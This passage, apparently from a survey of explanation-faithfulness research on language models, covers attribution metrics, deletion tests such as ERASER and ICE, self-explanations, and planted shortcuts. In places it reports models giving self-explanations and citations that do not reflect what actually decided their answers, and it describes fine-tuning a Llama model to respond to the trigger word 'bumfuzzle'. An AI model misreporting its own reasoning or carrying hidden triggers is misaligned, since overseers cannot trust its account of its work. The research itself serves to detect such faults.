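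These figures also need care because a model that hasn't seen the poster may be able to predict that its answer will probably change, but not what it will change to. If there is a 30% chance that it will keep its current list of genres, and the other 70% is spread over dozens of other lists, the current list is the best single prediction. Even a model that estimated these probabilities perfectly would then predict no change and be wrong 70% of the time.

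Javadov and colleagues avoided this problem by also asking models whether the available input was sufficient. When a model said it wasn't, the answer usually did change. But on the film task, the models had given this warning for a median of only 14% of the answers that later changed. When the models had both inputs, they also overstated what one could do alone. They claimed the plot summary alone would have given the same answer for about 77% of films, but it did so for about 45%. They said neither input alone would have been enough for 14% of films, but the true figure was 38%.

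On the driving questions, the models were better at identifying evidence. In 97% of the cases where they named a single set of cameras as decisive, human annotators had marked the same set. Removing each set in turn and seeing which one reproduced the answer matched the annotators in only 87% of the cases where it singled out one set. The models may have been reporting which cameras supported the answer, which a competent outsider could also have done.

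Models can learn to predict how a change to the prompt will affect their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function returned in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on thousands of such experiments to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The training also made the models substantially better at saying whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although the training data contained no such hints. The researchers don't claim that the models introspect, and they note that anyone with access to the model could make the edit instead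 of asking the model about it.

A model with the right tools could run a deletion test on itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances. Its solution is to let a model send the prompt, with the biasing information removed, to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. The model can then base its statement about what it would have said on that reply.

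### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to design the change themselves. A model labels a film review as negative, then makes the smallest edit it predicts would turn the label positive, for example by replacing "dull" with "engaging". It then labels the edited review in a new run. If the label flips, the explanation counts as faithful. In a second task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

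Larger models flipped their own labels much more often. On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, did so about 4% of the time, and the largest, with 70 billion, about 89%. Across ten models and both tasks, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made a greater share of their edits in the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

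The way the model was asked also affected its edits. In one version, it first listed the words responsible for its label and then changed only those. The edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the human annotations, but they did not flip the label more reliably. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human labels applies here, because the extra step made the explanations look more sensible without making them consistently more faithful.

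A high flip rate is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because any good writer can turn a negative review into a positive one, and almost any classifier will then change its label. The study didn't test whether another model's edits would have worked as well. The method has a more basic limitation when an answer has several possible sources. A model asked to edit the Forth Bridge prompt so that its answer becomes 1882 could change the date in the encyclopaedia, the railway history and the user's remark. The answer would probably flip, and the edit would count as faithful, but it wouldn't show which of the three had supplied 1890.

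## Comparing the methods on the same answers

Suppose two attribution methods score the words of "The bridge opened in 1890" for their effect on a model's answer. To compare two or more methods on the same model and input, researchers need a way to measure how far the results agree, and their choice of measure can determine what they conclude.

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.03 |
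| bridge | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| opened | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| in | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1890 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Top-k overlap is the share of words that two methods have in common when each method's k largest scores are compared, ignoring signs. Both methods have "1890" and "opened" as their top two, so the top-2 overlap is 100%. The top-1 overlap is 0% because Method A puts "1890" first and Method B puts "opened" first.

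Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Jain and Wallace used, looks at every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The two methods order six of the ten pairs the same way, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Taken alone, this suggests that the methods hardly agree, even though their top-2 overlap is perfect. Three of the four reversed pairs involve only "The", "bridge" and "in", whose scores are all close to zero, but τ gives them the same weight as a reversal between words that matter. Spearman's correlation, another common choice, depends on how far each word moves between the rankings, and is 0.5 for the same scores.

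Sign agreement is stricter than overlap because a word counts only if both methods also give it the same sign. For the top two words here, it is 50%, since "opened" makes the answer more likely according to Method A and less likely according to Method B.

Two unrelated rankings of five words would average a τ of 0 but a top-2 overlap of 40%. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how many inputs were ranked.

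### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The version published in 2024 reports interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one said the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

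The researchers then compared six methods. Two were LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the other four use gradients:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input
- gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the input's value
- Integrated Gradients

The text experiment used an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were the same word in the same position. This measure is strict, since two random orderings of the roughly 44 words in an average text would match in only about 2% of positions. Top-11 overlap, which ignores position, was 61% between the plain gradient and gradient × input, where chance would give about 25%. LIME's average Spearman correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.11.

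The data on criminal defendants, however, had only seven features, so the top five in two random orderings would overlap by 71% on average. Krishna and colleagues counted an overlap below 75% in the top five as a non-trivial disagreement, but an overlap just above that threshold is little evidence of agreement.

On this dataset, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was consistently weaker. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. The second pair also accounts for the feature's value, so it comes closer to measuring how much the feature contributed. For example, a defendant's number of earlier offences could have a steep gradient but contribute nothing if that number is zero.

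On photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Such a low figure is unsurprising, because two methods can highlight the same dog and still rank tens of thousands of pixels in different orders.

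In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new it was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is particularly risky because an explanation that reveals a model's strange behaviour will look wrong.

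Krishna and colleagues also asked how people resolved such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 people who said they had met the problem, 12 (86%) relied on rules of thumb or did not know what to do. The other two used some measure of faithfulness.

### Attention against the rest

In *Order in the Court* (2021), published a year before the problem was named, Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing the network's activations with those on a baseline input. The test data were film reviews and pairs of sentences. The classifiers were an LSTM, as in the 2019 dispute over attention, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The table gives the average τ, leaving out comparisons between a method and the SHAP version derived from it.

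| | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The five other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the five others | 0.18 | 0.17 |

For the LSTM, attention agreed less with the other methods than they agreed with each other, much as Jain and Wallace had found. For the transformer, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with each other. Poor agreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention in a transformer, because every method would fail by that standard.

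Disagreement between the two versions of SHAP is harder to justify, because both are meant to approximate Shapley values. On DistilBERT, their average τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable. Some of the disagreement may come from words with scores near zero, as in the five-word example. If the rankings also differ among the words that matter, at least one version approximates Shapley values poorly.

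*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gives a real case of low correlation between similar explanations. For one short film review, the heat maps from the methods looked much alike, and nearly all highlighted the word "technically", but the average τ was 0.01. Neely, Schouten and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention, because doing so assumes that one ideal ranking exists and that the established methods are close to it. They propose checking instead whether explanations match human intuition for the task. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, that would test whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. The 2021 paper's advice to use diagnostic tests of each method is better.

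Agreement isn't always low, either. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared methods on models that summarise news articles. Attention and DeepLIFT agreed best, putting 75% of pairs in the same order, compared with 54% for attention and LIME and 50% expected from random rankings. If there were no ties, 75% would correspond to a τ of 0.5, well above the 0.13 to 0.25 that Neely and colleagues found for attention and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT. Which methods agree seems to depend on the model and the task, so results for one classifier are a poor guide to results for another.

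### Favourite words and favourite positions

Some disagreement may arise because a method tends to highlight certain words or positions regardless of the text's content. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such tendencies using texts that contained nothing that could predict their labels. In one dataset, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas, with a random label. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on 8,000 such texts, training each model ten times from different random starting points. As expected, the models did no better than guessing.

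Kamp and colleagues then used six attribution methods to select the most important token in each of 1,000 new sequences. A method without positional bias should select all 20 positions equally often. They measured how far each method departed from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that don't overlap.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
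| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |

With ModernBERT, the plain gradient mostly picked tokens near the start. Integrated Gradients picked tokens more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. These biases varied with the input. When each sequence contained the same 18 punctuation marks in a random order, the plain gradient on ModernBERT had almost no position bias (0.05) but a strong bias toward particular marks (0.56).

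Kamp and colleagues call such preferences biases and attribute them to a combination of the method, the model and the random starting point. A preference for the first token need not be an error in the method. The random labels were no more related to that token than to any other, but the model's output could still be more sensitive to it, perhaps because of how the model processed openings in its original training. The plain gradient would then be measuring a real sensitivity, and would mislead only readers who assumed that the token with the most effect on the output was also the most informative.

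A second experiment used real sentences. The model classified whether a text described causes and effects, with an F1 score above 98%. Each text joined three sentences of the same kind, and the dataset included all six orders of each set of three. If one sentence always decided the answer, an unbiased method would find it equally often in first, second and third place. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially for texts with no causal content. These preferences were generally much smaller than on the artificial data, which is reassuring for anyone attributing an answer to whole sentences.

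Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is usually the biased one. On the artificial data, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the other methods' was always the one furthest from an even spread. But this is partly built into the comparison. If five methods are close to even and the sixth is not, the sixth will be the furthest both from an even spread and from the others. A majority can also share a fault, so the result doesn't justify settling disagreements between methods by majority vote.

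### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To rank methods, researchers usually delete what each one highlights and measure the effect. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, established the two standard measures:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | highlighted words only)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the probability of the model's answer, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should barely change it. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for a film review, 0.72 when it sees only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.55 when it sees only the other words. The sufficiency of those two words is 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06, and their comprehensiveness is 0.78 − 0.55 = 0.23. In the sufficiency score that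 Trinh and colleagues use for passages, higher is better.

Whether 0.23 is large depends on what removing two other words would have done, and neither measure includes that comparison. The measures can also fail to reveal that a method is biased. When Kamp and colleagues applied them to the sequences of unique punctuation marks, every method scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both. The plain gradient, the most biased method on most of the artificial data, had a sufficiency of 0.00, normally an excellent score. The models had learned nothing, so their output barely changed whichever tokens remained. This problem may be less severe for models that have learned their task.

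### Random words as a baseline

ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) supplies the missing comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and calculate

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with an empty input) / (score with the full input − score with an empty input)

They then do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less than the set the method chose. A method that chose tokens at random would have a win rate of about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55% to 60% weakly faithful, 50% to 55% near random, and anything lower "anti-faithful".

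In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty review at 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. These two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

Those results used deletion. The other operator, retrieval infill, replaces each unhighlighted token with one from another text in the dataset, after filtering out tokens that suggest a label. The review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". With infill, the score drops to 0.61, the retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty present infill as closer to the model's training data than deletion. It preserves the length of the text, but the result is hardly more natural than the "gorgeous seductive" that deletion leaves, so agreement between the operators doesn't rule out a shared fault.

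The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: judging the sentiment of single sentences, judging the sentiment of full film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying the topic of news articles. Basu and Chakraborty tested gradients and attention averaged over all heads and layers, using 500 texts for each task.

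Changing the operator moved attention across the 55% line in five of the 28 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, single sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, single sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

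In the first row, changing only the operator took the same model's attention scores from clearly better than random words to worse. The last three rows show much smaller differences of six to eight points, which happened to cross the line between better and worse than random. In half of the 28 combinations, the two win rates were within three points of each other. The choice of operator therefore usually matters little, but someone who has tried only one cannot know whether it matters a lot in their case.

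Deletion tended to give higher win rates than infill on short texts, but infill gave higher ones for most models on full film reviews, where keeping 20% of the tokens leaves a long string of fragments. Masks did far worse in a small test with GPT-2, where attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% when a token for unknown words replaced the removed tokens. Hase and colleagues had found masks among the best operators for BERT, but BERT was trained on masked text and GPT-2 was not. An operator that suits one kind of model can therefore be useless for another.

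With deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates for attention and gradients were below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty describe these explanations as worse than random and actively misleading to users. But half of the 18 were above 45%, and the paper's confidence intervals for a few other results extend up to 5.5 points either way, so many of the 18 may be about as good as random. The difference between the methods is more informative, with attention below 50% in four of its 28 combinations and gradients in 14 of theirs. We would expect a ranking with no information to fall below 50% about half the time, but the gradients' win rates ranged from 29.5% to 97.2%, which is far too wide a range for chance alone.

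For "gorgeous, witty, seductive" and three similar phrases, the gradient on Llama 3.1 did worse than every random set under both operators because it ranked a word such as "a" first and ignored the adjectives. This looks like the bias toward early tokens that Kamp and colleagues found in much smaller models.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested how often a comparison with random choices would change ERASER's result. They removed steps from chains of thought in ten models on six reasoning tasks. The two frameworks disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the result was favourable under ERASER but not under ICE. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on common-sense questions, removing the chosen steps produced a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the win rate was only 19% because almost any removal would have damaged the answer as badly. This is the strongest argument for a random baseline, and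 it applies to any deletion test that measures only how far a score fell.

### Is deletion a fair judge?

ERASER and ICE measure faithfulness only with deletion tests. Ranking methods by these tests favours LIME, ContextCite and leave-one-out, which estimate the effects of deletion, over gradients and attention weights, which measure something else.

Redundancy can make a correct attribution fall short of ICE's threshold for faithfulness. Suppose a prompt has five passages. An encyclopaedia and a railway history both give the date 1890, and the other three passages are irrelevant. The model copies the date from the encyclopaedia, and an attribution method correctly ranks that passage first. ICE keeps the top 20%, which is one passage, and the model still answers 1890. But a randomly chosen passage also preserves the answer two times out of five, when it is the encyclopaedia or the railway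 history. The correct attribution therefore beats only the three irrelevant passages, and its win rate of 60% is just below the threshold. A method that wrongly ranked the railway history first would also score 60%.

Comprehensiveness does worse. Removing the encyclopaedia leaves the answer unchanged, so the correct attribution scores zero, the same as naming an irrelevant passage.

Deletion is still a useful test. Someone who wants a short extract that preserves the model's answer should use sufficiency, and a gradient that picks "a" fails at that task, whatever else it measures. But as Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge, ICE measures behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. They also found practically no correlation between win rates and how well the highlighted words matched human annotations, so human labels can't replace a deletion test.

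Someone who uses several faithfulness metrics still has to choose among them. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that researchers proposed these metrics to help people choose between attribution methods, but there are now so many that users don't know which to follow.

### Comparing self-reports with computed scores

A model can also rank the words itself. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify film reviews and give every word an importance score, before or after its verdict. In other versions, it listed only the most important words. They compared these self-explanations with LIME and with occlusion, which is leave-one-out for single words. The self-explanations did about as well as LIME and occlusion on tests of faithfulness, but differed greatly from them on Krishna and colleagues' measures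 of agreement.

It is suspicious that such different rankings performed equally well, and this is partly because the tests were too coarse. The researchers had no access to token probabilities, so they used the confidence that ChatGPT stated, typically a round number such as 0.8 or 1.0. Removing one word from a long sentence often doesn't change that number. Leave-one-out then gives many words a score of zero, and a deletion test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones. Huang and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the existing tests.

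Another problem is that the request defined a score of −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive sentiment. In one review, ChatGPT gave "entertainment" and "education" 0.75 each and "of" zero, as a dictionary of pleasant and unpleasant words would. Such scores could be sensible ratings of the words without reflecting how ChatGPT reached its verdict.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma models and one Llama model for the most important phrases instead of numerical scores. The models, which ranged from 2 to 8 billion parameters, sorted 200 food recall notices by type of hazard and judged the sentiment of 200 film review extracts. Because the models' weights are public, the researchers could compare the phrases with gradients and attention as well as with human annotations.

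On the food notices, the phrases correlated clearly with what people had marked, but Randl and colleagues conclude that such explanations don't fully follow the model's decision process and that people may find them more convincing than they deserve. The evidence that the explanations depart from the model's process is weaker than the evidence that they match people's judgments, because human annotations are a reasonable standard for plausibility, while gradients and last-layer attention are not a settled standard for what a model did. If a self-report and a gradient disagree, either could be wrong, or both could be right, the gradient about sensitivity and the self-report about which words support the verdict.

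Randl and colleagues had more success when they asked the model for a minimal edit that would reverse the verdict, as Kalyvas and colleagues later did. For a review that said "Alas, these are only hints", Llama proposed "And indeed, these are more than just hints." The researchers recommend testing each edit on the model, because some don't reverse the verdict.

Training a model's explanations to match SHAP or another computed attribution would increase agreement between the two, but the explanations would inherit that method's choice of baseline and its blind spots. A model that learned to reproduce leave-one-out scores would produce explanations in which neither the encyclopaedia nor the railway history mattered. Zhou and colleagues' training method has the same limit, but its labels are at least easy to interpret because they record whether the answer would have been different.

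### Sorting the disagreements

Two methods may conflict because they measure different things. This is true of the plain gradient and gradient × input, and of leave-one-out and the Shapley value when inputs interact. More computation won't remove this kind of disagreement. Users can recognise it by writing down what each score would be if computed exactly, as with the two-passage formulas. If those exact scores differ, neither result is evidence against the other, and the user has to decide which quantity they meant to measure.

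Other conflicts come from settings, such as the choice of operator. The size of the unit can matter as much. In a small test by Basu and Chakraborty, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.13 for necessity on arithmetic problems when they removed single tokens and 0.80 when they removed whole reasoning steps. A tester can check whether settings explain a conflict by comparing both methods again with the same baseline, operator and units. Prompt wording needs more care, because a new wording changes the model's behaviour as well as the test. With GPT-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73% across five ways of asking about a sentence's sentiment, and accuracy ranged from 52% to 74%.

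Any remaining disagreement may be error, which is easiest to detect when a method's results change between runs. If Kernel SHAP gives a different ranking each time it draws new samples, its rankings can't be expected to match another method's, though more samples will help. The two versions of SHAP on DistilBERT probably disagree because an approximation doesn't reach its stated target, which a tester could check by computing exact Shapley values for some very short texts. The hardest error to find is one that is stable and shared by several methods, such as crediting the first token regardless of what it is. Comparing methods won't expose this error, so testers need inputs whose true role they already know.

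## Tests in which the decisive input is known

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that human judgments of which words matter reflect what a model should have done, so these judgments can't reveal an input's true role. Suppose a film review calls the plot dull and ends with "3 out of 10". Most readers would highlight "dull". But Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains such a rating, so the right highlight for these models is "3 out of 10". Such differences may be why Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between their faithfulness scores and human highlights.

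To know for certain which input decided a model's answer, researchers have to arrange the cause themselves. They have done this in the training data, in a network's weights, in retrieved passages, and in what a model knows. These tests use different senses of "decided", so an attribution method's success on one doesn't guarantee success on another.

### Shortcuts planted in training

A shortcut is a rule that works on a model's training data but would fail elsewhere. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions, and changed the labels to follow one of three rules:

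- one token: #0 means the label is 0, and #1 means it is 1
- token in context: #0 or #1 sets the label only if another special token is also present
- ordered pair: both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first sets the label

Two checks then tested whether the model used the shortcut. First, a model trained on the mixed data had to label nearly every text in a new set of shortcut examples correctly. The lowest accuracy on any such set was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM. Second, a model of the same design, trained only on the original data, had to do no better than guessing on the same texts. It scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts could explain the first model's near-perfect accuracy.

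A good attribution method should rank the shortcut tokens first. For the single sentences, the table gives the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked first under the first rule, or in the top two under the other rules. Sentences average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would score about 0.05 to 0.10.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
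|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The plain gradient was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. For toxic comments with a token in context, finding both required going an average of 26 places down the LSTM's ranking. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT.

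The scores also depended on how each method was set up. The plain gradient's scores above use the length of each token's gradient. Averaging the gradient's components instead reduced the score on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.42 for a single token, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the score for an ordered pair was 0.31 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.14 with padding tokens. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. All of these results come from a single training run per model, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

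The two checks show what the model depends on across a whole test set, but not what decided each answer. Bastings and colleagues chose the shortcut's label at random, so it matched the review's real sentiment about half the time. When they matched, the model might have given the same answer without the shortcut, just as it might answer 1890 without the encyclopaedia. So they repeated the test using only texts in which the shortcut reversed the original label, and got very similar results. In these texts the shortcut passes the but-for test, because a model that relied on the review would usually give the opposite answer.

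### Making the rest of the input useless

A planted feature can predict the label perfectly without the model using it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. A model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so nobody could say that the background was the correct attribution.

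Their solution is to make the original features less informative. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new labels. A model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a model that doesn't use the planted feature can only guess. If a model labels 95% of 200 test pictures correctly, it must be using that feature, because the probability of guessing that well is practically zero.

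Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers to tell similar bird species apart after reassigning the labels in this way. They altered the pictures in one class by blurring them, changing their brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Seventy of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69%, but random attribution would have averaged 40%, because the altered regions covered that much of the picture on average.

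The methods also found a watermark more easily than its absence. A missing watermark is just as informative, because it indicates that the picture belongs to the other class. Similarly, a language model might answer 1890 partly because no passage contradicts it, and a deletion test then has no passage to remove.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When these were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, and the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%.

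Someone looking for the rule in these attention weights would not find it. However, an LSTM mixes neighbouring words, so attention to "beer" may have picked up the article before it. The experiment shows that the positions with high weights are misleading, but it does not show that the useful information did not pass through those weights. Leave-one-out would probably fail here too, because the articles in a review are redundant.

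Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. Failing this test is a good reason not to use the method on that kind of model, but passing is less informative because even a slightly different shortcut can change the result. On full film reviews, for example, gradient × input found a single-token shortcut every time in Bastings and colleagues' LSTM, but its score fell to 0.35 when the token mattered only in context.

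### Following a shortcut through the network

Actors' names are a more realistic shortcut than invented tokens. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) placed one actor's name in a few positive film reviews and another's in a few negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. These "good" and "bad" actors appeared in about 0.3% of the training set. They tested the model on three versions of each review, one with the original actor, one with the good actor and one with the bad actor.

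Replacing the original actor's name with the bad actor's lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%. Replacing it with the good actor's lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by about four points when a name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those had the matching label.

Eshuijs and colleagues then used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the information passing between chosen components. The first layer appears to retrieve what the model has learned about the name, and a few attention heads in the last layers move this information to the position where the model gives its answer. Replacing a random name with the bad actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. Keeping the random name but copying in the bad actor's activations along this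 route lowered it by 11.0 points, so the route accounts for more than half of the effect. Switching off these heads reduced the average drop caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, with almost no effect on reviews that kept their original actor.

Swapping the name shows whether the verdict would have changed, and the patching shows part of how the name produced that verdict. Of the planted shortcuts, this one comes closest to establishing that a model took its answer from a particular input.

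The same heads can also provide attribution scores. Eshuijs and colleagues multiply each head's attention to a token by how strongly the information it would copy from that token favours one label over the other. They then add the results for the heads that matter most. This takes one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for their version of LIME. Both the new method and LIME distinguished the planted name from random names better than Integrated Gradients did, and the new method usually produced a wider gap between the planted and random names' scores than LIME.

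That test rewards a high score for the planted name in every review, although in most of them the name did not change the verdict. It therefore measures whether a method detects any influence, including influence too weak to decide the answer. The new method may also do worse when the meaning depends on a whole sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the network may then gather the information at the final full stop, so the method would give the full stop a high score. In "4/10", the method already scores "10" higher than "4", because the rating becomes clear only at the second number.

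### Networks built by hand

There is always some doubt about how a trained network works. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting the weights of small networks directly, so that each network performs one known calculation. It then compares attribution scores with the scores expected for each network.

But a known calculation doesn't determine a single correct set of scores. In one of the networks, some features cancel others. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the output and feature B cancels that addition, so the output is 2 when only A is present and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues compute their answer key by removing B first, which raises the output from 0 to 2, and then A, which lowers it back to 0. B therefore gets −2 and A gets 2. Leave-one-out also gives B −2, but it gives A 0 because removing A changes nothing while B is present. The Shapley value averages over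 both orders of removal and gives A 1 and B −1.

All three sets of scores correctly describe the same network, but only the first matches the benchmark's answer key. On the benchmark's cancelling features, a sampling estimate of the Shapley value had a mean squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for Integrated Gradients. Even exact Shapley values would have had some error, because the key is based on one order of removal.

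The same issue affects redundant inputs. One network outputs "true" if any of its inputs is true, and another only if all of them are. With two true inputs, these networks reproduce the redundant and joint cases from the two-passage example. Lee and colleagues' key divides the change in output equally between the two inputs in both cases. Integrated Gradients matched the key for both networks. Exact leave-one-out would have failed on both, even though its scores distinguish the two networks and the key does not.

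Hand-built networks are more useful for finding errors that don't depend on the choice of answer key. Kernel SHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, but on the network that needs every input to be true, their errors were 0.355 and 0.010, so at least one estimate must be poor. The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used attribution library. In one network, some inputs have no effect on the predicted class, but Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave them large scores. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step in the wrong place, and moving it reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

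Results from these hand-built networks may not hold even for trained networks that do the same job. On the cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 for the hand-built network but 0.060 for a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which makes gradients less likely to vanish. They acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance.

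For language models, they instead trained two versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the rare word "bumfuzzle". They then measured, roughly, what share of the positive attribution fell on that word.

| Method | Milder training | More aggressive training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value, by sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
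| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Both versions responded to the trigger every time, but the methods found it easily only in the second, aggressively trained version. That training had also damaged the model, which solved only 8.0% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 50.8% for the milder version. A method that looks perfect on a model dominated by its response to a trigger may therefore do badly on a more normal model that responds to the same trigger. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, so their ranking may carry over better than their scores.

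### Editing the fact in the source

The tests so far plant a cause during training or build it into the network. *Cited but Unused* tests existing models by changing a fact in the passages they retrieve. Suppose both passages in the Forth Bridge prompt give the year as 1890, and the model answers 1890. The tester changes the year to 1865 in both passages and asks again. An answer of 1865 means the model used the passages, and an answer of 1890 means it relied on memory. The case doesn't count if the model gives neither answer. It also doesn't count if the question itself mentions 1890, because the tester can't edit the question.

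The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 factual questions, each with five passages. Most answers contained a date or other number that the researchers could edit.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|
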